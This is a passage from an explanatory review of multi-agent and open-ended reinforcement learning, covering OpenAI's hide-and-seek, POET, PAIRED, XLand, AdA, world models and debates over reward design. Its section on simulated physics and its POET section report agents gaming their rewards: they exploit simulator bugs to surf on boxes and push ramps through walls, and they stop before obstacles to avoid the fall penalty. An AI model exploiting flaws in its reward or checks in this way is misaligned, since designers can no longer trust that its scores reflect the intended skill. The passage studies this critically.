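| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler was clearly steadier than the walker, but these figures show a smaller difference than OpenAI's summary, according to which the walkers fell over immediately. The walker survived its first few pushes at the lightest force, and neither agent lasted long at the heaviest.

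It is also unclear how much of the difference came from competition. The wrestler had practised holding its ground and was initially rewarded for standing near the middle of the ring, while the walker had practised moving forward and was doing so when it was pushed. A fairer comparison would have been with a humanoid trained alone to stand still while being shoved. Without it, the test shows that an agent can learn balance by wrestling, but not that it learns better from an opponent than from a well-chosen solo exercise.

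### The hide-and-seek world

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed two small teams of agents, hiders and seekers, in a flat area with movable boxes and ramps as well as fixed walls and rooms. The layout of the walls and rooms changed from game to game. The agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

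Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earned rewards during that period. After that, every hider got +1 at each step when the whole team was out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. An agent that strayed outside an 18-metre square lost 10 points. Agents got no reward for touching a box or a ramp, or for exploring.

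The agents learned through self-play, using the same standard algorithm as the wrestlers. Each acted on its own observations, which gave the positions of objects in view rather than images. During training only, the network that estimated future reward also received information hidden from the agents. OpenAI had used a similar aid to train its speaker and listener to communicate.

### Six stages

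Baker and colleagues identified six stages in the agents' behaviour:

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders block doorways or build shelters with boxes, and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the wall and climb over | About 100 million |
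| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps away during the preparation time and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to reach the hiders | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can move | After box surfing |

This is an autocurriculum. Seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a fort to get into, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers have learned to climb them. Box surfing arose because the hiders had left the locked ramps at the edge of the area. The seekers brought a box to one of these ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box, and moved across the floor on top of it to the fort. OpenAI wrote in its account of the project that it had seen some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

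Progress was slow, however. After learning ramp defence, the agents played about 270 million games before they found their next major strategy, box surfing. By then they had played roughly 90 billion steps in total.

### What the progress depended on

The sequence needed large-scale training. In one scaling test, agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, which is the number of short stretches of play combined for each update to the network. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games allotted. With batches of 32,000 or more, they reached it after similar numbers of games, and larger batches mainly saved time.

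The threshold probably exists because new strategies rarely succeed at first. A seeker that drags a ramp halfway to a wall gets no reward, and its first successful climb happens by luck in one game among thousands. A small batch may contain no such games, or too few to stand out from the noise.

Competition pushed agents to find new strategies, but the strategies available to them also depended on how much variety the designers built into the worlds. When Baker and colleagues randomised less from game to game, fewer stages emerged. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a simpler version with one room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, and found four stages. Surfing was probably missing because the hiders needed the only box to block the door.

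### Comparison with curious agents

Another way to get agents to explore without a task is to reward them for novelty. Baker and colleagues trained agents in the same world with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the reward tracked only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes around without apparent purpose. They interacted with the boxes even less meaningfully when it tracked everything the hide-and-seek players observed. The researchers also tried a curiosity reward based on prediction errors instead of visit counts.

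OpenAI concluded that, as worlds get larger, competition would be a more scalable way to teach "human-relevant skills" than rewarding novelty. The comparison does favour competition. When novelty is measured over a full description of the world, an agent can earn rewards for endless new situations that don't matter, such as standing at a slightly different angle to a box, just as it can for finishing a shelter. Competition gives agents a reason to finish the shelter, because they lose the game if it has a gap.

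The skills agents learned in hide-and-seek look human partly because people chose a children's game and filled its world with walls, doorways and ramps. An agent rewarded for staying out of sight there will probably build something we recognise as a fort. Competition among agents with other bodies or goals may not lead to anything that people would find useful or even understand.

### Five tests of transfer

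Agents that build forts may not have learned to build in general, so Baker and colleagues devised five tests. They trained three kinds of agent on each: one that had played hide-and-seek, one that had been rewarded for novelty, and one that started from random weights.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Stay in place, watch objects move away to the left or right, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty agent |
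| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it, and go back to where it started | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock boxes in several rooms in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as the agent that started from scratch, but slower to learn |

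Baker and colleagues called the gains "not drastic". The result in the last row is the most damaging, since these agents had spent hundreds of millions of games learning to build shelters. When they had to enclose a cylinder instead of themselves, they learned no faster than an agent trained from scratch.

They explained that the skills were "entangled". One large set of weights produced the right movements for the situations that come up in hide-and-seek, with no separate component for carrying a box to a chosen spot. Carrying was tied to the presence of seekers, the time left and the location of the doorway. Further training cannot easily isolate one skill without disturbing the rest. They suspected that where the hide-and-seek agent did better, it was reusing its representations of objects and its surroundings, and that doing better on the remaining tests would have required it to reuse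 skills.

Baker and colleagues also tested agents from different stages of the original training. On the two building tests, an agent from the running-and-chasing stage did as well as the later ones, although it had not yet learned to build forts. The later stages seem to have added little that the agent could use in other tasks.

Hide-and-seek provides little evidence that agents trained in a competitive world could quickly learn work that people want done. This may be because the agents only ever needed their skills for one game. OpenAI expected skills to carry over better from more diverse worlds, where agents must use the same skill in many contexts. That prediction is reasonable, and DeepMind's XLand later tested it with automatically generated games.

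### What the physics allowed

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects stories of AI systems surprising their designers, including several from hide-and-seek. In early versions, the floor was endless, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away backwards with it, blocking the seekers' view. They won every time. The researchers then enclosed the area, and the penalty for leaving it served as an extra safeguard. The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps permanently by pushing them into a corner at an angle that made the simulator pass them through the wall.

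Box surfing also relied on a flaw in the simulated physics. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move itself and the box across the floor. This would be impossible in the real world. Two of the six stages, box surfing and the hiders' defense against it, therefore depend on this flaw.

That weakens the strong interpretation of the experiment, that such worlds will produce human-relevant skills without limit. After about 110 million games, the agents' new strategies no longer made physical sense. They were clever, but they relied on errors in the simulator. Agents can earn reward by exploiting such errors just as readily as by using useful techniques, and longer training gives them more time to find both.

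The physics also limited agents to the tools they were given. They could move, grab and lock objects, but they could not break them, join them or make new ones. Agents may also fail to discover a strategy that is available to them. In one variant of the game, they never built a large fort that the researchers had considered possible.

Baker and colleagues presented hide-and-seek as a proof of concept and did not make the strong claim themselves. They described the game's space of strategies as "inherently bounded" and thought agents were unlikely to go beyond the six stages without changes to the game. OpenAI was more hopeful in its post, suggesting that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior".

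### Longer, larger and faster runs

No published rerun has produced a seventh stage. The most substantial, reported in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), used the same world, network and training settings as OpenAI's original experiment and reproduced the progression as far as ramp defence, up to five times faster. *SRL* describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, and one of the system's developers, Yi Wu, had also worked on the original experiment.

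They then doubled the playing area but kept the game the same length, so the hiders had to find and secure the ramps across more ground in the same preparation time. With the same computing power, the agents took almost twice as long to learn ramp defence. A run with more than 15,000 processor cores halved that time. These results are good evidence that the early stages did not arise by chance. They are weaker evidence about whether a larger run would go further, because Mei and colleagues used ramp defence as their endpoint and did not report what happened after it.

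Smaller replication attempts tend to alter the original game. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), for example, let the agents fly and trained them on a hand-designed curriculum, so its results cannot show whether the original sequence of strategies would recur.

Simulation has become much faster. Madrona, an engine from Stanford, runs thousands of copies of a world at once on a graphics processor. Its version of hide-and-seek reached 1.9 million steps per second on a single consumer card. Projecting from that speed, agents could in principle get through all six stages in about a day and a half, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to looking for a seventh.

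Researchers have mostly used fast simulation for other things. Stanford's *High-Throughput World Simulation for Agent Training* (2025), a set of lecture slides, covers a driving simulator that cut training from over ten hours to under five minutes, a six-a-side video game and a range of obstacle courses. The slides also describe a limit in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, where adding parallel worlds kept increasing the data produced per second long after training had stopped making good use of each piece of data. One project used the surplus data to train agents to cooperate with a wider range of partners.

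*A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) describes another simulator designed for speed, meant for problems like search and rescue. Its hiders can stay put, move at random or try to evade the searchers. It tests how well a team can search an area and does not involve building forts.

The newest successor, MirroS's technical report *AgentGarten* (2026), replaced the untrained networks with a pre-trained AI model. The model received generated images of the world and acted by writing short programs. One hider prepared the scene, then one seeker took over. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its own play and added written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10. In one game, a seeker fell short on a jump, so it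 moved the ramp closer and tried again.

The pre-trained model took 50 games and the 2019 agents took 100 million, but *AgentGarten* rightly warns against treating this as a ratio of learning speeds. The 2019 agents had to discover from scratch that objects can be moved and climbed, whereas the pre-trained model had already learned from text what ramps and walls are for and mainly had to learn to handle them in this world. It may well also have been trained on descriptions of the original experiment, which are common online. Either way, agents had already found the reported strategies in 2019, and the pre-trained model's speed in finding them again owes more to human text than to competition.

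## Making worlds and tasks that do not run out

Baker and colleagues thought their hide-and-seek agents would discover little more unless the game changed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had already argued more generally, in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, that agents co-evolving on a fixed task, such as winning at Go or pushing an opponent off a pedestal, will not learn to write poetry or invent mathematics, however long they continue. They argued that the environment has to change as well, and eventually the reward does too.

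### What counts as open-ended

An open-ended process keeps producing new things that can still be learned from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formal definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be mazes, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

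- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The first condition means that an observer who stops studying will always encounter a bigger surprise later. The second means that more study always improves the observer's predictions.

Random noise fails this test. On a television showing static, every picture is different, but an observer soon learns that each dot is equally likely to take any value. After that, new pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so there is no novelty. If someone kept switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, the surprises would continue, but earlier channels would not help the observer predict the next one, so there would be nothing to learn.

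A solved game fails too, because an observer who already knew a perfect strategy for Go would never be surprised by how a new version of AlphaZero did against it. But AlphaGo kept finding winning moves that human professionals did not expect, and they played better after studying them. An average player could follow AlphaZero's progress only up to a point, after which its moves would be too strange to learn from.

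The definition therefore depends on who is watching and for how long. A system can also meet it without being generally intelligent. AlphaGo counts as open-ended for human observers, though it can only play Go. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended system need not explore its whole problem, and cite the simple attacks that beat superhuman Go programs.

### POET: obstacle courses that evolve

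Wang and colleagues built POET to invent obstacle courses while training walkers to cross them. Each walker is a two-dimensional body with two legs, four motors and ten range-finders to sense the ground ahead. Its course can include stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, and a short list of numbers sets their size. The walker earns reward for moving forward and gets −100 if it falls. It solves the course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

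POET starts with flat ground and one untrained network, then repeats three steps:

1. **Create courses.** POET picks courses where the walker already scores at least 200 and changes their numbers slightly at random. It keeps a new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial. The most novel courses get priority. In the main experiment, at most 20 courses were active at once, and the oldest made way for new ones.
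2. **Train the walkers.** Each walker practises on its own course.
3. **Swap walkers.** POET tries walkers on one another's courses, and a visitor that does better than the resident replaces it.

The training step uses a method called evolution strategies. It tests n randomly altered copies of a network and moves the weights θ towards the changes that scored well:

θ ← θ + α (1/nσ) Σᵢ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

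Here εᵢ is the random change in copy i, σ sets its size, E is the copy's score on the course, and α sets how far the weights move.

With swapping turned off, POET solved none of the hardest grade of courses. In one run with swapping, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. Its copy on a new course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then tried the copy on the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling walker and, with further training, scored 349 against the kneeling walker's 309. The kneeling walker had not learned to stand after another 3,000 rounds of practice on flat ground. Across three full runs, about half of the attempts to replace a walker succeeded.

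Training a walker from scratch on one of POET's hard courses did not work. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough hills and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried raising the difficulty steadily towards a target course, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed for the other two.

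These comparisons are biased toward POET because the targets were courses it had already invented and solved. They are still good evidence that indirect training can produce skills that direct training misses. But POET is not guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance, which is a serious drawback if the target is general intelligence.

The original POET also ran out of useful new courses. *Enhanced POET* (2020) counted these with a measure called ANNECS. According to *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), a course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard and some agent eventually solves it. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The enhanced version replaced the short list of numbers with a richer description of terrain, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. Every course still tested only walking, however, so even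 an endless supply would not teach an agent unrelated skills such as negotiation.

### PAIRED: a designer rewarded for regret

POET relies on people to decide which scores make a course too easy or too hard. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, let a neural network learn to set the difficulty instead. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners. A designer builds mazes by placing the start, the goal and blocks on a grid. A "protagonist", the agent they want to train, and an "antagonist" both try to solve each maze. The designer's reward is the protagonist's regret:

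Regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

Here θ is the maze and U is the reward an agent collects in it. The antagonist is trained to increase this difference and the protagonist to reduce it.

Suppose an agent scores up to 1 for reaching the goal, and more for getting there quickly. With made-up numbers, four mazes might compare like this:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
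| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Corridor with one turn | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only for making the protagonist fail would get the same reward for the walled-in goal as for the long maze, and the protagonist would learn nothing from the walled-in goal. PAIRED's designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails too. Its reward is highest for the corridor, the easiest maze the protagonist has yet to master. Once the protagonist also scores 0.8 there, the regret falls to zero and the long maze becomes the best choice.

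The designer and antagonist share a goal, so they can be treated as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. By the minimax theorem, if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes that were not used in training. In a labyrinth, the PAIRED agent reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for an agent trained on mazes designed only to make it fail and 0% for an agent trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agent succeeded in only 18% of trials and the other two never did.

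PAIRED's weak point is the antagonist. True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible agent, but PAIRED uses this second learner instead. If neither agent can yet solve a difficult but solvable maze, the designer gets no reward for building it. Regret also doesn't distinguish useful skills from useless ones, because it only measures whether one agent has learned something the other has not.

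### Asking a model what is interesting

In a large world, an agent could spend forever on tasks that are learnable but pointless, such as stacking blocks in a slightly different order each time. *OMNI* (2023) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on human data, to choose learnable tasks that are also interesting. The idea is that people find it hard to define "interesting" but have written so much about what interests them that a model can learn it from their writing.

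*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a model invent the tasks as well, by writing the code for new environments. The model proposes a new task based on a few related ones from an archive. A model then checks whether the proposal is new and worthwhile compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. This check helps because models are often better at judging ideas than at coming up with good ones, and because the whole archive is too long for the model to read at once.

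In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (July 2026) used a model that can interpret video to suggest training tasks for agents playing small team battles from StarCraft. After each round of training, they gave the model recordings of recent games, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and it recommended what the agents should practise next. A simple text-matching program then converted its answer into the closest valid task.

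In one battle, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers but still lost to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so win rates alone would have given no reason to continue with the task. The video model continued with it, and the win rate rose to about 80%. The method produced better curricula than a text-only version or methods based on numerical scores, although the video model was small and took only about 1% of the training time.

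The video model still chose from a fixed list of battles, so it improved the order of existing tasks but added none. *OMNI-EPIC* does add tasks, but only in worlds that can be programmed. Relying on human taste keeps the search close to things people care about, but it may also exclude an odd-looking task that would have led to something useful, as the stumps did for POET's kneeling walker.

### XLand: billions of games in one world

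The largest test of task variety came from DeepMind. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a 3D world that can generate its own landscapes and games. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals are built from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a yellow cube or seeing an opponent. A goal can offer several options, each requiring one or more relations to hold at once. The reward at each step is

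r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

where φᵢⱼ is 1 if relation j of option i holds and 0 if not. The agent therefore earns 1 whenever every relation in at least one option is true.

In hide-and-seek, each player's goal is a single relation. The seeker must see the hider, and the hider must not be seen. Goals with three options of three relations each allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. These range from pure competition to pure cooperation, and many are mixed-motive.

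Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to learn from, so XLand filters them. Before training on a task, the agent plays it ten times, and so does a policy that acts at random. The agent trains on the task only if the agent rarely scores high, it usually beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. The thresholds change during training, as XLand copies the best agents' settings and varies them. In one comparison, removing this filter cut performance by about 65%.

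DeepMind trained five generations of agents. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of other players. The first two generations used a form of single-player self-play in which an agent earned reward for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This taught the agent to change things in the world, which an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal might have avoided.

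### Why one score was not enough

Stooke and colleagues could not average the agents' rewards across tasks, because an agent can earn reward for almost all of the 900 steps in some tasks and for only a few in others. The tasks with more reward would dominate the average. An agent could also fail completely on a minority of tasks and still have a high average. Judging agents by their worst result does not work either, because a single impossible task gives every agent a zero.

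They therefore divided each agent's score on a game by the best score that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve. They then sorted each agent's results from worst to best and compared agents on the lower half, from the 0th to the 50th percentile. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile in that range and higher at one or more.

Suppose a specialist scores 100% on four of ten games and zero on the rest, while a generalist scores 30% on all ten. The specialist has the higher average, 40% against 30%, but XLand's method ranks the generalist higher because the lower half of the specialist's scores are all zeros.

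The benchmark was the best known score, which rose during training whenever a stronger generation beat it. DeepMind used this changing benchmark to guide training, but reported results on a fixed set of test tasks and opponents. This method can show that one generation has improved on the last, but not how far either is from perfect play, let alone general intelligence.

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by playing 1,678 combinations of landscape and game with seven different sets of co-players. All were held out from training:

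| Measure on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the agent is compared with other trained agents, not with perfect play. The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible even for a person, for example because they required making an unwilling opponent hold an object. DeepMind could therefore say that its agent scored in every test task a human could solve, though scoring took only one rewarded step out of 900. This is a much weaker achievement than solving every task.

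The agent also scored in many of the 42 tasks that people designed by hand, including capture the flag. In one task, it had to reach a higher floor without a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. But it could not build several ramps in a row. It also fell into chasms that it should have bridged, because it had never encountered a place in training that it could not get out of. When another player was following it, it did not work out that it could lead that player to the target.

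Skills transferred much better in XLand than in hide-and-seek. Stooke and colleagues took a selection of the hand-designed tasks and trained the agent on each for another 100 million steps, about half an hour. Its score rose from 39% to 77% of the most reward any agent could conceivably earn. An agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9% and earned nothing on most tasks. This supports OpenAI's prediction that skills carry over better when agents have to use them in many contexts. But all the tasks shared the same controls, objects and physics, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to a different kind of world.

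### AdA: learning a new task within minutes

XLand's agents had to play a new task well at the first attempt, while their successor, AdA, had to work out the task's rules by experiment. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that make objects change when they meet. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide part or all of a rule, so the agent must try things and remember what happened.

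AdA got between one and six attempts at each training task, and it kept its memory when the world reset after each attempt. Its weights stayed fixed during a test, so any improvement between attempts came from what it remembered. DeepMind drew a pool of 25 billion tasks from over 10⁴⁰ possible ones by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. A filter favoured tasks where the agent's estimated regret was highest, an idea related to PAIRED's.

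Extra attempts improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly as people on most tasks, though the human players complained of lag. AdA could solve some tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required intricate control.

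People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one called Spacer Tool, where the player has to use one object to move another. This is easy for people, who have done it all their lives, but such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA had learned how to experiment, but only with the kinds of solution its training had led it to expect.

Training on 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on 200 million, and the gap was larger for a bigger network. But new skills still became rarer over time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA stayed open-ended for a human observer for about a month of training, before the limits of the tasks and of the network began to show. The number of tasks is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because two of XLand's billions of games may differ only in the colour of a cube.

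AdA also complicates the case for multi-agent training. The version that was compared with human players trained without opponents or partners. A separate version trained on a mix of solo and fully cooperative tasks, so it had no opponents either, and it learned to divide up the work with a copy of itself. A good supply of tasks can evidently drive much of the learning that self-play gets from competition.

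### Worlds that a model generates

People wrote the physics and building blocks of all these worlds. Hughes and colleagues suggested that learned world models could supply a wider range of worlds. A world model is a network trained to predict, often as video, what happens next when an agent acts. It can learn from recordings of games or the real world, so nobody has to program each object.

DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in at 24 frames per second. The scenes stayed consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind used them to test an agent called SIMA. Its successor, SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on DeepMind's Gemini model and plays video games by looking at the screen. SIMA 2 first learned from human demonstrations and then practised on its own. Gemini proposed tasks and scored the attempts, and the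 results became training data for the next version. DeepMind reported that the agent improved at tasks it had previously failed, and that the same process worked in worlds made by Genie 3.

A stricter test is whether skills learned inside a world model work outside it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent trained only on recorded play and on practice inside a model learned from those recordings. Its skills carried over to the actual game, though unreliably. It was the first agent trained this way to mine a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it succeeded in under 1% of attempts.

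Errors in the world model are the main obstacle to training agents in generated worlds. OpenAI's hiders learned to push ramps through walls because of a flaw in the simulator, and agents can exploit a world model's mistakes in the same way. What is behind a door may also change between an agent's visits. This matters little in a short search for an object, but a society of agents needs houses, debts and promises to persist.

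A world shared by several agents is harder to make than a world for one, because it has to show every player the same events from different positions and respond to all of their actions at once. Enigma Labs's Multiverse (2025) did this for two cars in a racing game. When DeepMind announced Genie 3, it listed accurate interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. This is a central weakness for the proposal, since the agents are supposed to learn mainly from one another.

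A world model also has a limited supply of novelty. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot be open-ended for an observer who can learn the whole collection. They think it could become open-ended if it kept producing new combinations and something outside the model tested their quality. XLand had such a test for every task, because each goal was a formula that the simulator could check. A generated village has no such formula, so someone has to decide what its inhabitants should be rewarded for.

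## Why a reward for intelligent behaviour is hard to write

The rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaZero's designers could write its reward in one line: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A simulated village has no rules for winning. An inhabitant who digs a ditch may be irrigating a field, setting a trap or digging aimlessly, and the simulator records the same moved earth in each case. To reward intelligent behaviour directly, a designer would need a function that takes in what happened at each step and returns a higher number the more intelligent the behaviour was, and nobody knows how to write one.

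Success is also an unreliable guide to intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has settled on "yes", but this time that answer gets the player shot. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, so a reward for surviving that round would go to the less intelligent player.

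A designer therefore has to either measure success over so many situations that luck averages out, or reward something simple and hope that intelligence develops along the way.

### Measuring intelligence across every possible world

Legg and Hutter took the first option. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

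The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent's policy, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is one environment, including its rule for giving out reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

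Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A weighting like this is needed because there are infinitely many environments, and this one favours agents that try simple explanations first. If chess took 20 bits more to describe than some guessing game, it would count for about a millionth as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, therefore gets a very low score. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn simple patterns in many environments.

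No computer can calculate this score. To find K(μ), you would have to check whether any shorter program also describes μ. Some of those programs run for ever, and no general method can identify which ones, so you can find a short description without ever being sure that it is the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

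The choice of reference computer is a second difficulty, and approximation would not remove it. Changing the computer alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for the length of a long program, but the weights depend exponentially on K, so a 20-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) built a reference computer that gives enormous weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy and gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. By choosing the computer this way, they could bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum score. They could also push AIXI, the theoretical agent that the original measure ranks highest, arbitrarily close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter co-invented,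 is "entirely subjective".

A designer who picks the reference computer in effect decides which worlds and goals matter, which the measure was supposed to determine. The formula also scores a whole policy across many worlds, but an agent learning in one village needs feedback on what it just did. XLand was a workable version of the idea, with a large but finite set of games, each with its own checkable goal.

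### The case for a simple reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend the second option in *Reward is enough*. They argue that intelligence does not need its own reward, because in a rich enough world it is the best way to get almost any other reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. In another example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery for shaping new pebbles or found a pebble-collecting corporation.

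"Reward is enough" makes two claims of different strength. The first is that we can understand the abilities we call intelligent as serving the pursuit of reward. The second is a conjecture that powerful reinforcement learners will develop general intelligence when placed in complex environments. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly this would happen, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. Their main practical evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward given only for winning. This shows that one reward can produce many skills, though all of them are skills at one board game.

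Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2020 that researchers training agents that learn from one another would choose rewards of little importance in themselves and get the interesting abilities as by-products. For example, a designer might reward a population of agents for gathering virtual food. Competition for the food might lead them to work out their world's physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The designer would reward gathering food because those skills, though people would care far more about them, are much harder to recognise and reward. Ngo also worries about the motives such agents would acquire.

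Hide-and-seek is a small-scale example of what Ngo describes, because the agents learned to build shelters even though OpenAI never rewarded building. But the agents learned few such unrewarded skills, and those skills barely helped with other tasks.

### How much depends on the world

If almost any reward works, the environment must determine what the agents learn. On a flat simulated beach scattered with stones, the pebble collector's best policy is to walk around picking them up. It can found a corporation only in an environment that already has customers, workers and contracts, or where other agents could invent them. In the hide-and-seek experiments, agents with the same reward but less varied layouts went through fewer stages, so the results fit this objection as well as they fit Ngo's prediction.

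A rich environment is not enough either. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles has no reason to learn about tides if a bug in the simulator lets it duplicate pebbles. The environment must therefore require intelligence and offer no easier way to earn the reward. Nature may have met both conditions over billions of years, but the hide-and-seek environment did not, because seekers could exploit its physics to "surf" on boxes.

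A designer who relies on by-products also has little control over which ones appear. Silver and colleagues accept that different environments may produce powerful forms of intelligence with quite different abilities. They leave the choice of environment to particular applications, since their question is the more general one of what could drive intelligence at all. This is reasonable in a theoretical paper, but someone who wants an agent that can do useful work needs to know which environment to choose.

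TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says that its supporters repeat it without specific evidence. This criticism is too harsh on the first claim, which is a way of explaining abilities and can be useful without a decisive experiment. It is stronger against the conjecture, because if a pebble collector never became intelligent, a defender could always blame the learning algorithm or say that the world had not been rich enough.

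The hypothesis may well be true of the natural world. To use it to build AI, researchers would have to build a world that requires intelligence instead of writing a reward for it, and the experiments so far suggest that this is also very hard.

### One number for many aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the assumption that reward should be a single number. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, and the importance of each changes with circumstances. An agent in a simulated society would face similar conflicts, for instance when winning an argument now would make someone trust it less later.

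The usual way to combine several aims is to give each a weight and add them up, but this rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, with these made-up scores:

| Policy | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

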